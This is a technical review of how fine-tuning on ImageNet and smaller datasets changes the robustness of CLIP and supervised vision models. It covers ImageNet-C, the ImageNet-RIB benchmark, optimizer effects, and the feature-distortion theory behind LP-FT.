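Accuracy rises by 19 to 28 points on all three sets of edited ImageNet photographs and by 13 to 18 points on ImageNetV2. No other set gains more than 7 points. ImageNet-Drawing and ImageNet-Sketch both replace photographs with something like a drawing, but only ImageNet-Drawing starts from ImageNet's own pictures. The LAION-2B model gains 20.9 points on ImageNet-Drawing and loses 0.7 on ImageNet-Sketch.

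This is probably because the photographs used to make ImageNet-C come from the same collection as the training photographs. Fine-tuning presumably teaches a model which of several similar class names ImageNet uses for a given kind of picture, and that knowledge still applies when the picture is blurred or noisy. The same knowledge should help less with a toy or a painting, where the main difficulty is recognising the object in an unfamiliar form.

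A different explanation is that ImageNet-C uses the same classes as ImageNet. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024) suggested this in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* after comparing two supervised networks trained on ImageNet with two zero-shot CLIP models pretrained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image-text pairs. The supervised networks did better on most robustness tests, including ImageNet-C. But shared classes cannot be the whole explanation, because the CLIP models did better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which also use ImageNet classes.

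Fine-tuning may not help with every alteration of ImageNet's photographs. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, measured shape bias using images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Shape bias is the proportion of correct answers based on shape rather than texture. After fine-tuning, it fell from 0.473 to 0.345 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.575 to 0.401 for ViT-B/32, so the fine-tuned models relied more on texture.

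Tu and colleagues also tested fine-tuned models on Stylized ImageNet, in which style transfer replaces the texture of ImageNet images. An OpenAI ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 23%, while Wang and colleagues report 25.8% for the zero-shot version. The small difference means little because the two papers may not have used identical test images. Still, there is no sign of the large gain seen on ImageNet-C. Greater reliance on texture could also make a model more fragile under noise and blur, which damage fine texture. That would fit the fall in the odds ratio, though none of these experiments tests the link directly.

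### How robust zero-shot CLIP is to corruptions

Fine-tuning can only remove robustness that a model already has, and zero-shot CLIP is much less robust on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP models with standard ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture. The standard ViT-B/16 reached 60.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C and the zero-shot CLIP version 43.9%, but on ImageNet-R the standard model reached only 50.9% and the CLIP model 77.8%.

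A large part of the gap on ImageNet-C reflects the standard model's higher clean accuracy (84.2% against CLIP's 68.4%). After accounting for clean accuracy, Wang and colleagues judged the two groups' effective robustness to be comparable, though their figures are consistent with a small advantage for CLIP. If the standard ViT-B/16 kept its odds ratio of 0.28 at CLIP's clean accuracy, it would score 38% on ImageNet-C, about 6 points less than CLIP. By the same rough calculation, CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-R is nearly 50 points. In Hwang and colleagues' figures, the zero-shot ViT-B/16 models have no advantage on ImageNet-C, since their odds ratios of 0.32 and 0.34 are within the range of their supervised counterparts.

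The standard ViT-B/16 is not a perfect baseline either, because it may have been trained on more data than its description suggests. Wang and colleagues describe their standard models as trained on ImageNet, but 84.2% is about 5 points higher than Hwang and colleagues' ViT-B/16 reaches with ImageNet alone and AugReg. It almost exactly matches Hwang and colleagues' models pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

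Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy also depends heavily on how severe the corruption is. In Maharana and colleagues' tests, ViT-B/16 fell from 67.7% on clean ImageNet images to an average of 24.5% at severity 5, only 36% of its clean accuracy. For most corruption types, accuracy fell noticeably even at severity 1. Changing the captions to suit the corruption made little difference. Wang and colleagues likewise found that captions optimised by an automatic search barely improved accuracy on ImageNet-C, which suggests that the weakness is in the image encoder.

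CLIP's pretraining data may explain why the model handles sketches better than noise. Captioned images from the web include many drawings, paintings and toys, but probably few photographs with heavy artificial noise or frosted-glass blur. Wang and colleagues suspected this and tried to test it by removing test images that closely resembled pictures in YFCC100M, part of CLIP's pretraining data. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet. These results are suggestive at best, since YFCC100M covers only a small part of that data.

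### Results by type of corruption

Wang and colleagues give results for each of the 15 corruption types. Averaged within ImageNet-C's four families, the two ViT-B/16 models compare as follows:

| Family | Zero-shot CLIP | Standard model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 37.5% | 53.0% | 15.5 |
| Blur | 39.2% | 55.9% | 16.8 |
| Weather | 50.0% | 64.8% | 14.8 |
| Digital | 47.2% | 65.0% | 17.7 |
| Clean images | 68.4% | 84.2% | 15.8 |

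The gap in every family is close to the gap on clean images, so CLIP is not unusually weak against any one family. The gap varies much more between individual corruptions. It is 7.8 points for reduced contrast and 10.0 for fog, but 19.6 for JPEG compression, 21.7 for pixelation and 21.9 for elastic distortion. Zero-shot CLIP therefore performs comparatively well on corruptions that wash out the whole image and badly on those that disturb its local structure. The standard model was more accurate on all 15 corruptions. With ViT-B/32, CLIP was more accurate only on snow, by 2.8 points.

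These comparisons do not show which corruptions fine-tuning improves accuracy on most, because the two models also differ in other ways. Hwang and colleagues' before-and-after figures are averages over the corruptions, so a gain of about 20 points could include a much smaller gain, or even a loss, on a particular type such as JPEG compression. Someone interested in a specific corruption should test the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on it.

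### Does CLIP pretraining still help after fine-tuning?

Once a model has trained on ImageNet, CLIP pretraining gives it no visible advantage on ImageNet-C over supervised pretraining. It does leave a clear advantage on ImageNet-R. The comparison below uses Hwang and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16, and all the models in it had trained on ImageNet before the test:

| Pretraining | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Odds ratio on ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
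|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only, with AugReg | 79.2% | 56.0% | 0.33 | 38.0% |
| ImageNet-21K | 81.8% | 58.3% | 0.31 | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-21K-P | 84.3% | 61.4% | 0.30 | 51.5% |
| ImageNet-21K, with AugReg | 84.5% | 66.5% | 0.36 | 56.8% |
| CLIP, OpenAI data | 85.3% | 62.6% | 0.29 | 65.9% |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 85.5% | 63.0% | 0.29 | 68.8% |

The supervised model trained on ImageNet-21K with AugReg scores 3.5 to 3.9 points higher on ImageNet-C than the two CLIP models, despite slightly lower clean accuracy. The same is true for ViT-B/32. The supervised model with AugReg reaches 60.5% on ImageNet-C with 80.7% clean accuracy, while the CLIP models reach 57.9% and 57.5% on ImageNet-C with higher clean accuracy.

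AugReg includes changes in brightness and contrast, which gives the supervised models an advantage unrelated to labels or captions. The model pretrained without AugReg on ImageNet-21K-P, a variant of ImageNet-21K, scores 61.4% on ImageNet-C, 1.2 to 1.6 points below the CLIP models. Its clean accuracy is also 1.0 to 1.2 points lower, which is enough to explain the difference. So CLIP pretraining does about as well as supervised pretraining without AugReg, even though the CLIP models had seen many times more images.

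The unknown timm recipe also complicates this comparison. The CLIP models may have been fine-tuned with alterations like AugReg's and still scored lower, or they may have been fine-tuned without them, in which case adding them might close the gap. The published figures could fit either case, and a fair test would fine-tune all the encoders with the same recipe. On ImageNet-R, though, the CLIP models score 9 to 12 points higher than the best supervised model, so captioned web data still helps with renditions after fine-tuning, even though no such benefit appears for corruptions.

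## What happens when the fine-tuning set is small or has other classes?

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can remove most of a CLIP model's accuracy, even on clean photographs. In the main benchmark for this question, two CLIP models lost an average of 38 points of accuracy on datasets they had not been fine-tuned on, and accuracy on ImageNet-C fell too. The size of the drop depends heavily on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. With a different optimizer and a low learning rate, CLIP models lost only 1 to 6 points on average.

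### How ImageNet-RIB works

ImageNet's training set has about 1,280 photographs per class. Many people who fine-tune a model have far fewer, often of classes that ImageNet lacks. Hwang and colleagues built ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark) to measure what fine-tuning on smaller datasets does to a model. It uses eight ImageNet variants: the five natural shifts, ImageNet-Cartoon, ImageNet-Drawing and ImageNet-C. The procedure has four steps:

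1. Measure the pretrained model's accuracy on all eight datasets.
2. Fine-tune the model on one of them.
3. Measure accuracy again on the other seven and average the seven changes. This average is the robustness improvement, or RI.
4. Go back to the pretrained model and repeat with the next dataset, until each has served once for fine-tuning. The average of the eight RIs is the mean robustness improvement, or mRI.

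In symbols, with n = 8 datasets:

$$RI_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right), \qquad mRI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RI_i$$

Here A_pre^(j) is the pretrained model's accuracy on dataset j, and A_i^(j) is its accuracy on dataset j after fine-tuning on dataset i. A negative mRI means accuracy fell on average. Because the score uses raw accuracy, it does not separate a loss of robustness from general forgetting.

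The standard recipe is 10 epochs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.001, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 64 images. Hwang and colleagues applied it to models already fine-tuned on ImageNet, which kept their trained classification head, and to zero-shot CLIP models, which kept their text classifier.

The benchmark understates the losses from fine-tuning on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing. All three are made from the same ImageNet validation photographs, so fine-tuning on one exposes the model to the photographs behind the other two. For example, after fine-tuning on ImageNet-C, the LAION-2B ViT-B/16 rose from 58.4% to 85.1% on ImageNet-Drawing.

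### Results with plain fine-tuning

The CLIP models started with the highest average accuracy and ended with the lowest. These are the results for ViT-B/16 models that had already trained on ImageNet, with averages over the eight datasets:

| Pretraining | Average before | mRI | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only, with AugReg | 42.7% | +1.3 | 44.0% |
| ImageNet-21K | 50.1% | −0.1 | 50.0% |
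| ImageNet-21K, with AugReg | 57.8% | −5.5 | 52.3% |
| CLIP, OpenAI data | 60.6% | −38.0 | 22.6% |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 61.5% | −38.1 | 23.4% |

The result is stable across random seeds. Three runs of the LAION-2B model averaged −38.2, with a standard error that rounds to zero.

The losses on ImageNet-C are just as severe. The LAION-2B model scored 63.0% before this round of fine-tuning, but 24.5% after fine-tuning on ImageNetV2, 8.5% after ImageNet-A and 32.6% after ImageNet-Cartoon. The supervised model trained on ImageNet alone started at 56.0% and stayed between 51.3% and 57.4%, whichever dataset it was fine-tuned on. On average it lost about 2 points on ImageNet-C, a loss that is not apparent from its positive mRI.

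Fine-tuning on ImageNetV2 lowered the LAION-2B CLIP model's accuracy on corrupted images (ImageNet-C) by 38.5 points, to 24.5%, mostly because the model also got worse at classifying clean images. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 85.5% to 59.0%. If the odds ratio between corrupted and clean images had stayed at 0.29, that drop would have lowered ImageNet-C accuracy to about 29%, a loss of roughly 34 points. The other 5 or so points suggest that fine-tuning also made the model more fragile under corruption.

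### Fine-tuning on the originals of ImageNet-C

Several of the fine-tuning sets contain drawings or cartoons, which might be what damages the models. Hwang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the ImageNet validation set, which contains ordinary photographs of all 1,000 classes. The models had already trained on the ImageNet training set, so neither the classes nor the type of image was new. The main difference was the amount of data, 50 photographs per class. Accuracy (in %) changed as follows:

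| Test set | CLIP, OpenAI data | CLIP, LAION-2B | ImageNet-21K, with AugReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation (now training data) | 85.3 → 99.9 | 85.5 → 99.9 | 84.5 → 99.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 62.6 → 45.7 | 63.0 → 41.8 | 66.5 → 69.7 |
| ImageNet-Cartoon | 76.3 → 75.0 | 78.2 → 73.0 | 75.1 → 84.5 |
| ImageNet-Drawing | 55.7 → 33.4 | 58.4 → 30.6 | 54.9 → 55.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 75.7 → 59.9 | 75.6 → 59.4 | 74.0 → 70.6 |
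| ImageNet-R | 65.9 → 34.9 | 68.8 → 36.3 | 56.8 → 54.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.3 → 13.9 | 41.5 → 12.6 | 43.2 → 42.2 |

The OpenAI model lost 16.9 points on ImageNet-C and the LAION-2B model lost 21.2, even though every ImageNet-C image is a corrupted copy of a photograph they had just trained on. They classified almost all the originals correctly, but fewer than half of the corrupted copies. The supervised model also memorised the originals, but it gained 3.2 points on the copies.

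Fine-tuning on the full ImageNet training set appeared to raise CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 20 points, but here the OpenAI model lost accuracy on it, so sharing a source with the test images does not guarantee a gain. Near-perfect accuracy on the originals is a misleading measure of clean accuracy here because it only shows that the model fits its training data. ImageNetV2 is a fairer measure because its photographs are new to the model. The OpenAI model lost 15.8 points on ImageNetV2, almost as much as on ImageNet-C, which again suggests general forgetting.

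### Fine-tuning on other classes

Stanford Cars is a dataset with 196 classes of car, so it gives a model almost no practice with ImageNet's animals, tools and furniture. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned four zero-shot ViT-B/32 models on it and then tested them on ImageNet and its variants, using the text classifier throughout. The table also gives the odds ratio between corrupted and clean images:

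| Pretraining data | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-100M | 52.5% → 43.9% | 27.3% → 20.8% | 0.34 → 0.34 |
| LAION-400M | 59.6% → 14.2% | 35.1% → 5.8% | 0.37 → 0.37 |
| OpenAI | 60.2% → 5.7% | 35.9% → 2.6% | 0.37 → 0.44 |
| LAION-2B | 66.6% → 6.8% | 41.6% → 2.9% | 0.36 → 0.41 |

(The paper appears to have swapped the clean starting values for OpenAI and LAION-400M, since its other results list them the other way round. The difference of 0.6 points does not affect the conclusion.)

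Three of the four models lost nearly all their accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy on corrupted images collapsed because accuracy fell on all images. The OpenAI model, for example, also fell from 67.1% to 8.7% on ImageNet-R. The odds ratio did not fall for any model, so there is no sign that corruptions became harder relative to clean images, but this is weak evidence when accuracies are so close to zero.

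Some of the accuracy lost on classes missing from the fine-tuning set may be easier to recover than it looks. Mai and colleagues (2024), whose work Hwang and colleagues discuss, found that the features stay mostly intact and that the loss comes largely from badly calibrated class scores. Adjusting the scores after fine-tuning recovers much of the accuracy. This could matter for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which cover only 200 classes. The finding cannot explain the collapse after fine-tuning on the ImageNet validation set, because no class was missing there.

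### How many images per class are enough?

To isolate the effect of dataset size, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a zero-shot LAION-2B model on subsets of the ImageNet training set with different numbers of images per class. The smaller the subset, the more accuracy the model lost on both clean ImageNet and the shifted datasets. Changing the learning rate or the number of epochs did not remove the effect.

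When several models were fine-tuned on small samples of the eight benchmark datasets, the CLIP models' accuracy on the other datasets first collapsed and then recovered as the sample grew. With fewer than 10 images per class, the LAION-2B models lost accuracy even on the dataset they were fine-tuned on. The ImageNet-21K model with AugReg did too, but its loss was far smaller.

The full benchmark fits this pattern only roughly. The OpenAI ViT-B/16 lost 51.6 points after fine-tuning on ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 images, and 15.3 after fine-tuning on ImageNet-C, which has 3.75 million. But it lost 48.5 points after fine-tuning on ImageNet-Sketch and 28.9 after fine-tuning on ImageNet-Cartoon, although both have about 50 images per class. Part of that gap is probably because ImageNet-Cartoon shares photographs with two of the test sets.

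The number of training steps does not explain the damage. Ten epochs take about 1,200 steps on ImageNet-A and nearly 600,000 on ImageNet-C, yet the ImageNet-A run did far more harm. Accuracy on the other datasets also dropped early in training. One plausible explanation is that the first steps damage the features and only a large, varied dataset can rebuild them.

Ordinary overfitting is also a poor explanation. The supervised ImageNet-21K model with AugReg fitted its fine-tuning data fastest and the OpenAI model slowest, yet the OpenAI model collapsed. Stopping early did not help. When Hwang and colleagues held out a fifth of each fine-tuning set and kept the model from the epoch with the best held-out accuracy, the LAION-2B model's mRI was −40.4.

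### Where the models change

Hwang and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to look for the damage inside the network. CKA measures how similar a set of images are to one another in a layer of one model, then compares those similarities with the ones in a layer of another model. A high score means the two layers organise the images in nearly the same way.

In all the ViT-B/16 models compared, fine-tuning on ImageNet-R changed deeper layers more than earlier ones. The two CLIP models changed more than the others overall, especially in the early layers. The second fully connected layer in the sixth of the network's 12 blocks changed sharply, while the layer just before it did not. This sharp change was larger in models with more pretraining data.

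If that layer caused the collapse, freezing it should have helped, but the LAION-2B model's mRI fell further, from −38.1 to −50.1. The large change in the layer therefore seems to be a symptom of the damage. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that changes in a model's representations predict how much zero-shot accuracy it loses, while changes in attention mainly reflect how far it has adapted to its new task. Tracking representation changes could warn of forgetting during training without labelled test data, even if it does not identify the cause.

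### Why the optimizer matters

The collapse largely disappears with AdamW, another common optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.00001. These are the mRI scores for ViT-B/16 models after plain fine-tuning:

| Starting model | SGD, 0.001 | AdamW, 0.001 | AdamW, 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, OpenAI | −31.2 | −47.7 | −0.9 |
| Zero-shot, LAION-400M | −32.5 | −49.2 | −2.2 |
| Zero-shot, LAION-2B | −37.4 | −52.1 | −2.6 |
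| Fine-tuned on ImageNet, OpenAI | −38.0 | −58.6 | −5.7 |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet, LAION-2B | −38.1 | −56.1 | −4.8 |

The models trained with AdamW at the low rate still learned their new tasks, with over 99% accuracy on the fine-tuning data. At the higher rate, the zero-shot models reached only 28 to 51% accuracy on that data.

The two optimizers turn gradients into weight changes differently. Leaving out momentum for SGD and weight decay for AdamW, one step changes a weight w by

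$$\Delta w_{\text{SGD}} = -\eta\, g, \qquad \Delta w_{\text{AdamW}} = -\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate, g the gradient, m a running average of recent gradients, v a running average of their squares and ε a tiny constant. Under SGD, weights with large gradients move furthest. AdamW divides by the typical size of the gradient, so all weights move by roughly similar amounts, on the order of η per step. This is why 0.001 can be a moderate learning rate for SGD and a destructive one for AdamW.

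Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, explain why SGD works poorly for some models. They measured the gradients in each layer of seven pretrained models before fine-tuning. In the vision transformers, the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, had far larger gradients than the rest. SGD therefore changes this layer too much or the other layers too little. Lowering the learning rate shrinks every layer's steps in the same proportion, so the imbalance remains. That may be why Hwang and colleagues still found a large loss when they ran SGD at rates down to 0.00005.

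Kumar and colleagues tested the explanation by freezing the first layer, which holds only 0.7% of the weights of a ViT-B/16. Across five tasks with natural shifts, among them satellite images and tumour slides from different hospitals, CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged these accuracies:

| Method | Reference test sets | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| AdamW | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| SGD with the first layer frozen | 92.1% | 75.9% |

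Freezing the small first layer during SGD fine-tuning closed almost the entire gap with AdamW. Freezing it under AdamW helped little further, as one would expect if AdamW already avoids the problem. The large gradients in this layer seem to arise when the optimizer used for fine-tuning differs from the one used for pretraining. Kumar and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet architecture with each optimizer, and only the version pretrained with AdamW had outsized first-layer gradients and did badly when fine-tuned with SGD.

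The same experiments suggest why the supervised models held up better on ImageNet-RIB. Under shift, a supervised ViT-B/16 scored almost the same with SGD (75.8%) as with AdamW (75.6%). SGD trailed AdamW by 8.1 points for CLIP ViT-B/16 and by 15.4 points for the larger CLIP ViT-L/14. Fine-tuning with SGD therefore puts CLIP at a disadvantage in comparisons with supervised models.

The optimizer may not explain the whole collapse. Kumar and colleagues chose the best of six learning rates for each method and found a gap of 8 points, much smaller than the gap of 30 or more points on ImageNet-RIB. Their average also depends heavily on one task, DomainNet, where SGD's results varied widely between runs. They did not test synthetic corruptions. Freezing the first layer on ImageNet-RIB would be a direct check, and a more promising one than freezing the layer in the sixth block.

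### Does more pretraining data make the loss worse?

Hwang and colleagues conclude that models pretrained on the largest datasets lose the most robustness, and that some end up less accurate than models pretrained on much less. Under SGD, their zero-shot models fit the first part of this claim:

| Model | Pretraining data | Average before | mRI | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-100M | 38.6% | −7.3 | 19% |
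| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 42.6% | −23.8 | 56% |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 41.4% | −27.0 | 65% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 48.7% | −33.0 | 68% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | LAION-2B | 57.2% | −16.9 | 30% |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M | 15.3% | −2.6 | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | Conceptual 12M | 21.4% | −7.1 | 33% |
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 36.8% | −24.1 | 65% |

Models with more data generally lost a larger share of their accuracy as well as more points (last column), so higher starting accuracy doesn't fully explain their larger losses. The LAION-100M and LAION-400M models started only 4 points apart, yet one lost three times as many points as the other. Starting accuracy does matter for the two weaker ResNets, which started at 15.3% and 21.4% and so could not have lost 24 points.

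These models also differ in ways other than size. The LAION-100M model comes from a separate project on CLIP's tendency to read text in images, so its data may be of a different kind. Architecture also matters. With the same LAION-2B data, ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, lost about half as many points as ViT-B/32.

The results with AdamW at the low learning rate weaken the claim further. The zero-shot ViT-B/16 models rank in the same order as under SGD, with LAION-2B losing the most, but they differ by only 1.7 points. Among the models first fine-tuned on ImageNet, the two CLIP models still lose more than the supervised ones, which score +1.7 and −2.2. But the OpenAI model now loses slightly more than the LAION-2B model, although its pretraining set was a fifth of the size.

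The models with more pretraining data also end with higher averages. Subtracting the losses from the starting averages leaves the zero-shot LAION-2B model at 50.9%, compared with 48.0% for LAION-400M and 47.9% for OpenAI. The LAION-2B model fine-tuned first on ImageNet ends at 56.7%, while the supervised model trained only on ImageNet reaches 44.4% at most. These results therefore give no good reason to prefer a model with less pretraining, though the optimizer and learning rate should be chosen carefully when the pretraining set is large.

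## Why does fine-tuning lose robustness, and how does training the head first help?

Fine-tuning can lose robustness because it changes a model's features mainly for inputs that resemble the training data. The classification head adapts to the changed features and then fits the largely unchanged features of other inputs badly. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proved this for a simple linear network and called the effect feature distortion. The problem is worst when the head starts untrained, so the paper's remedy, LP-FT, first trains the head alone (a linear probe) and then fine-tunes the whole model. LP-FT does well on natural shifts. CLIP needs it less than other models because its zero-shot classifier is already a good head. The theory does not predict a loss of robustness to noise and other corruptions.

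### The two-layer linear model

The network in the proof has two layers and no nonlinearity. A matrix B turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into k features, and a head v combines the features into one output:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

The correct outputs follow the same form, with an ideal head v⋆ and ideal features B⋆. Pretraining supplies features B₀ close to B⋆. The n training inputs are the rows of a matrix X, and their correct outputs form the list Y. These inputs span only m of the d possible directions, where m is smaller than d − k. Kumar and colleagues give the example of 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features and training data that span 5,000 directions. Many networks then fit the training data perfectly, and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

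Fine-tuning minimises the squared error on the training data by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow. The loss and its gradient with respect to the features are

$$\hat{L}(v,B) = \lVert X B^\top v - Y \rVert^2, \qquad \nabla_B \hat{L} = 2\,v\,(X B^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

If a direction u is at right angles to every training input, then Xu = 0. The gradient with respect to B has X as its last factor, so multiplying it by u gives zero. The features Bu therefore keep their pretrained values throughout fine-tuning while the features of the training inputs change, and the same head has to work for both.

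Under gradient flow, vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant during training, so the head v cannot change much in size without a matching change in the features B. With a single feature, the square of the head weight minus the squared length of the feature vector never changes.

### A worked example

Suppose the correct output is 2x + 2y, and all training data lie on the x-axis. The model has one feature, and pretraining has given it the weights (0.707, 0.707), which point in exactly the right direction. The ideal head is 2.83, since 2.83 × 0.707 = 2. Fine-tuning starts with the head at 0.

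The training data contain no information about y, so the feature's y-weight stays at 0.707. Its x-weight b and the head v must satisfy two conditions at the end of training:

$$v\,b = 2, \qquad v^2 - b^2 = 0^2 - 0.707^2 = -0.5$$

The first equation is the condition that the network fits the training data, and the second is the conserved quantity with the constant y-weight left out. The solution is b = 1.505 and v = 1.329. The network now gives x the correct weight of 2, but y a weight of only 1.329 × 0.707 = 0.94. The head stopped growing too early because the feature's x-weight had also grown, so a smaller head was enough to fit the training data.

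LP-FT first trains the head with the features frozen and arrives at 2.83. The training error and the gradient are then both zero, so the second stage changes nothing and both weights stay at 2.

Repeating the calculation for other starting heads shows how much depends on this one number:

| Starting head | Final head | Final feature | Weight on x | Weight on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.505 | (−1.329, 0.707) | 2 | −1.06 |
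| 0 | 1.329 | (1.505, 0.707) | 2 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.505 | (1.329, 0.707) | 2 | 1.06 |
| 2.5 | 2.525 | (0.792, 0.707) | 2 | 1.79 |
| 2.83 (linear probe) | 2.83 | (0.707, 0.707) | 2 | 2 |

All five networks fit the training data perfectly. If the head starts with the wrong sign, the network even ends up with the wrong sign on y. A starting head that is only roughly right, such as 2.5, preserves most of the response to y.

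### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem extends this to any number of features and puts a floor under the error on shifted data. Let L_shift(t) be the expected squared error on shifted data after fine-tuning for a time t. Then, for every t,

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{shift}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

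Three of the quantities in the formula matter most:

- φ measures how badly the starting head is aligned with the ideal one, with φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|. A random or zero head normally makes it large.
- ε is the error in the pretrained features. It lowers the floor because the errors from pretraining and from fine-tuning could cancel out, although Kumar and colleagues think this very unlikely.
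- The cosine compares the directions the pretrained features respond to (R₀) with the directions missing from the training data (S⊥). The theorem requires it to be positive, which means that every combination of features responds to something outside the training data.

Σ describes how the shifted data spread over the input directions, and σ_min is its smallest singular value. σ_min must be positive, so the shifted data must extend into directions that the training data do not. The vector w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆ is the ideal network written as a single list of weights.

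In the proof, fine-tuning never changes the features outside the training directions, so a low error there requires the head to end up close to the ideal head. If the head starts far from the ideal one, it has to move a long way, and the conserved quantity then forces a large change in the features of the training inputs, which causes errors on those inputs. Fine-tuning from such a head therefore always leaves errors either outside the training directions or on the training inputs. The proof ignores constant factors, so the formula is better evidence that the error cannot vanish than of how large it will be.

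Kumar and colleagues also find that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, a linear probe's error under shift becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. On the reference distribution, fine-tuning has the lower error because it can correct slightly wrong features, whereas no head on top of those features fits the data exactly.

The guarantee for LP-FT is much narrower. It covers only perfect pretrained features, as in the worked example, where the linear probe leaves no error for the second stage to correct. Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper limit on LP-FT's error for imperfect features, the case that matters in practice, so the support for LP-FT is mainly experimental.

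### Why early stopping does not cure the problem

In the linear model, stopping fine-tuning early cannot prevent the loss of robustness, because the theorem's lower bound on the error applies at every moment of training. Overfitting therefore doesn't explain the loss in that model. In the worked example, the weight on y climbs steadily from 0 to 0.94, so it is closest to the correct value of 2 at the end of training. When the weight on x has reached 1, halfway to its target, the weight on y is 0.62.

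Kumar and colleagues tested the same prediction on real networks by using the shifted test data, which practitioners don't normally have, to choose fine-tuning's learning rate and stopping point. This raised fine-tuning's average accuracy on ten natural shifts only from 59.3% to 61.3%. The linear probe, with its regularization chosen the same way, reached 67.1%. Fine-tuning overtook the probe only on the satellite images in FMoW, by 40.2% to 37.1%.

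### How LP-FT works and what it achieves

After the linear probe, LP-FT starts from the probe's head and updates all the weights, usually at a lower learning rate than plain fine-tuning. The probe adds little compute because the encoder does not change. Practitioners had used the procedure before, but not to preserve robustness.

Kumar and colleagues compared LP-FT with a linear probe and with plain fine-tuning from a random head. Half of the ten shifts used CLIP models and the other half used ResNet-50s pretrained with MoCo, a method that learns from unlabelled images. The table gives accuracy under shift (in %):

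| Fine-tuning data and shifted test | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL-10 | MoCo | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | MoCo | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30, other subtypes of each class | MoCo | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17, other subtypes of each animal | MoCo | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| FMoW, North America to Africa and Europe | MoCo | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
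| DomainNet, sketches to photos, paintings and clip art | CLIP | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet, average of four shifts | CLIP | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| Average of all ten shifts | | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

The four ImageNet shifts are the usual five without ObjectNet, and LP-FT's average on them can be calculated from its ten-shift average. Over all ten shifts, LP-FT beats plain fine-tuning by an average of almost 10 points. On the six reference test sets, it averages 85.7%, against 85.1% for fine-tuning and 82.9% for the linear probe. Kumar and colleagues round the 0.6-point gain over fine-tuning up to 1%. LP-FT has the highest accuracy under shift in every row except Entity-30, where the probe's 0.9-point lead is within the margin of error.

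The gain over fine-tuning varies widely around the average. It is 25 points on DomainNet, and the average without DomainNet is about 8. The gain averages 15 points on the five CLIP shifts but only 4 on the five MoCo shifts.

Plain fine-tuning beats the linear probe in the cases where the theory expects it to:

- **The shifted data closely resemble the training data.** CIFAR-10.1 copies CIFAR-10's collection procedure, and fine-tuning leads the probe there by almost 10 points. On ImageNetV2 it leads by 71.5% to 69.7%.
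- **The pretrained features are poor.** With an older MoCo model whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse, fine-tuning reached 71% on Living-17's shifted test set and the probe 66%.

LP-FT still did best on CIFAR-10.1. On FMoW's reference test set, it scored 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for plain fine-tuning, possibly because the pretrained features did not suit satellite images well and so were not worth preserving.

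### Do real networks distort their features in this way?

If the theory is right, fine-tuning should move the features of reference images further than those of shifted images, and LP-FT should move both much less. Kumar and colleagues measured the distance between each image's features before and after training. On Living-17, the average distance under plain fine-tuning was 0.0188 for reference images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. Under LP-FT, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009. Across five datasets and both methods, the features of reference images moved further in nine of the ten comparisons.

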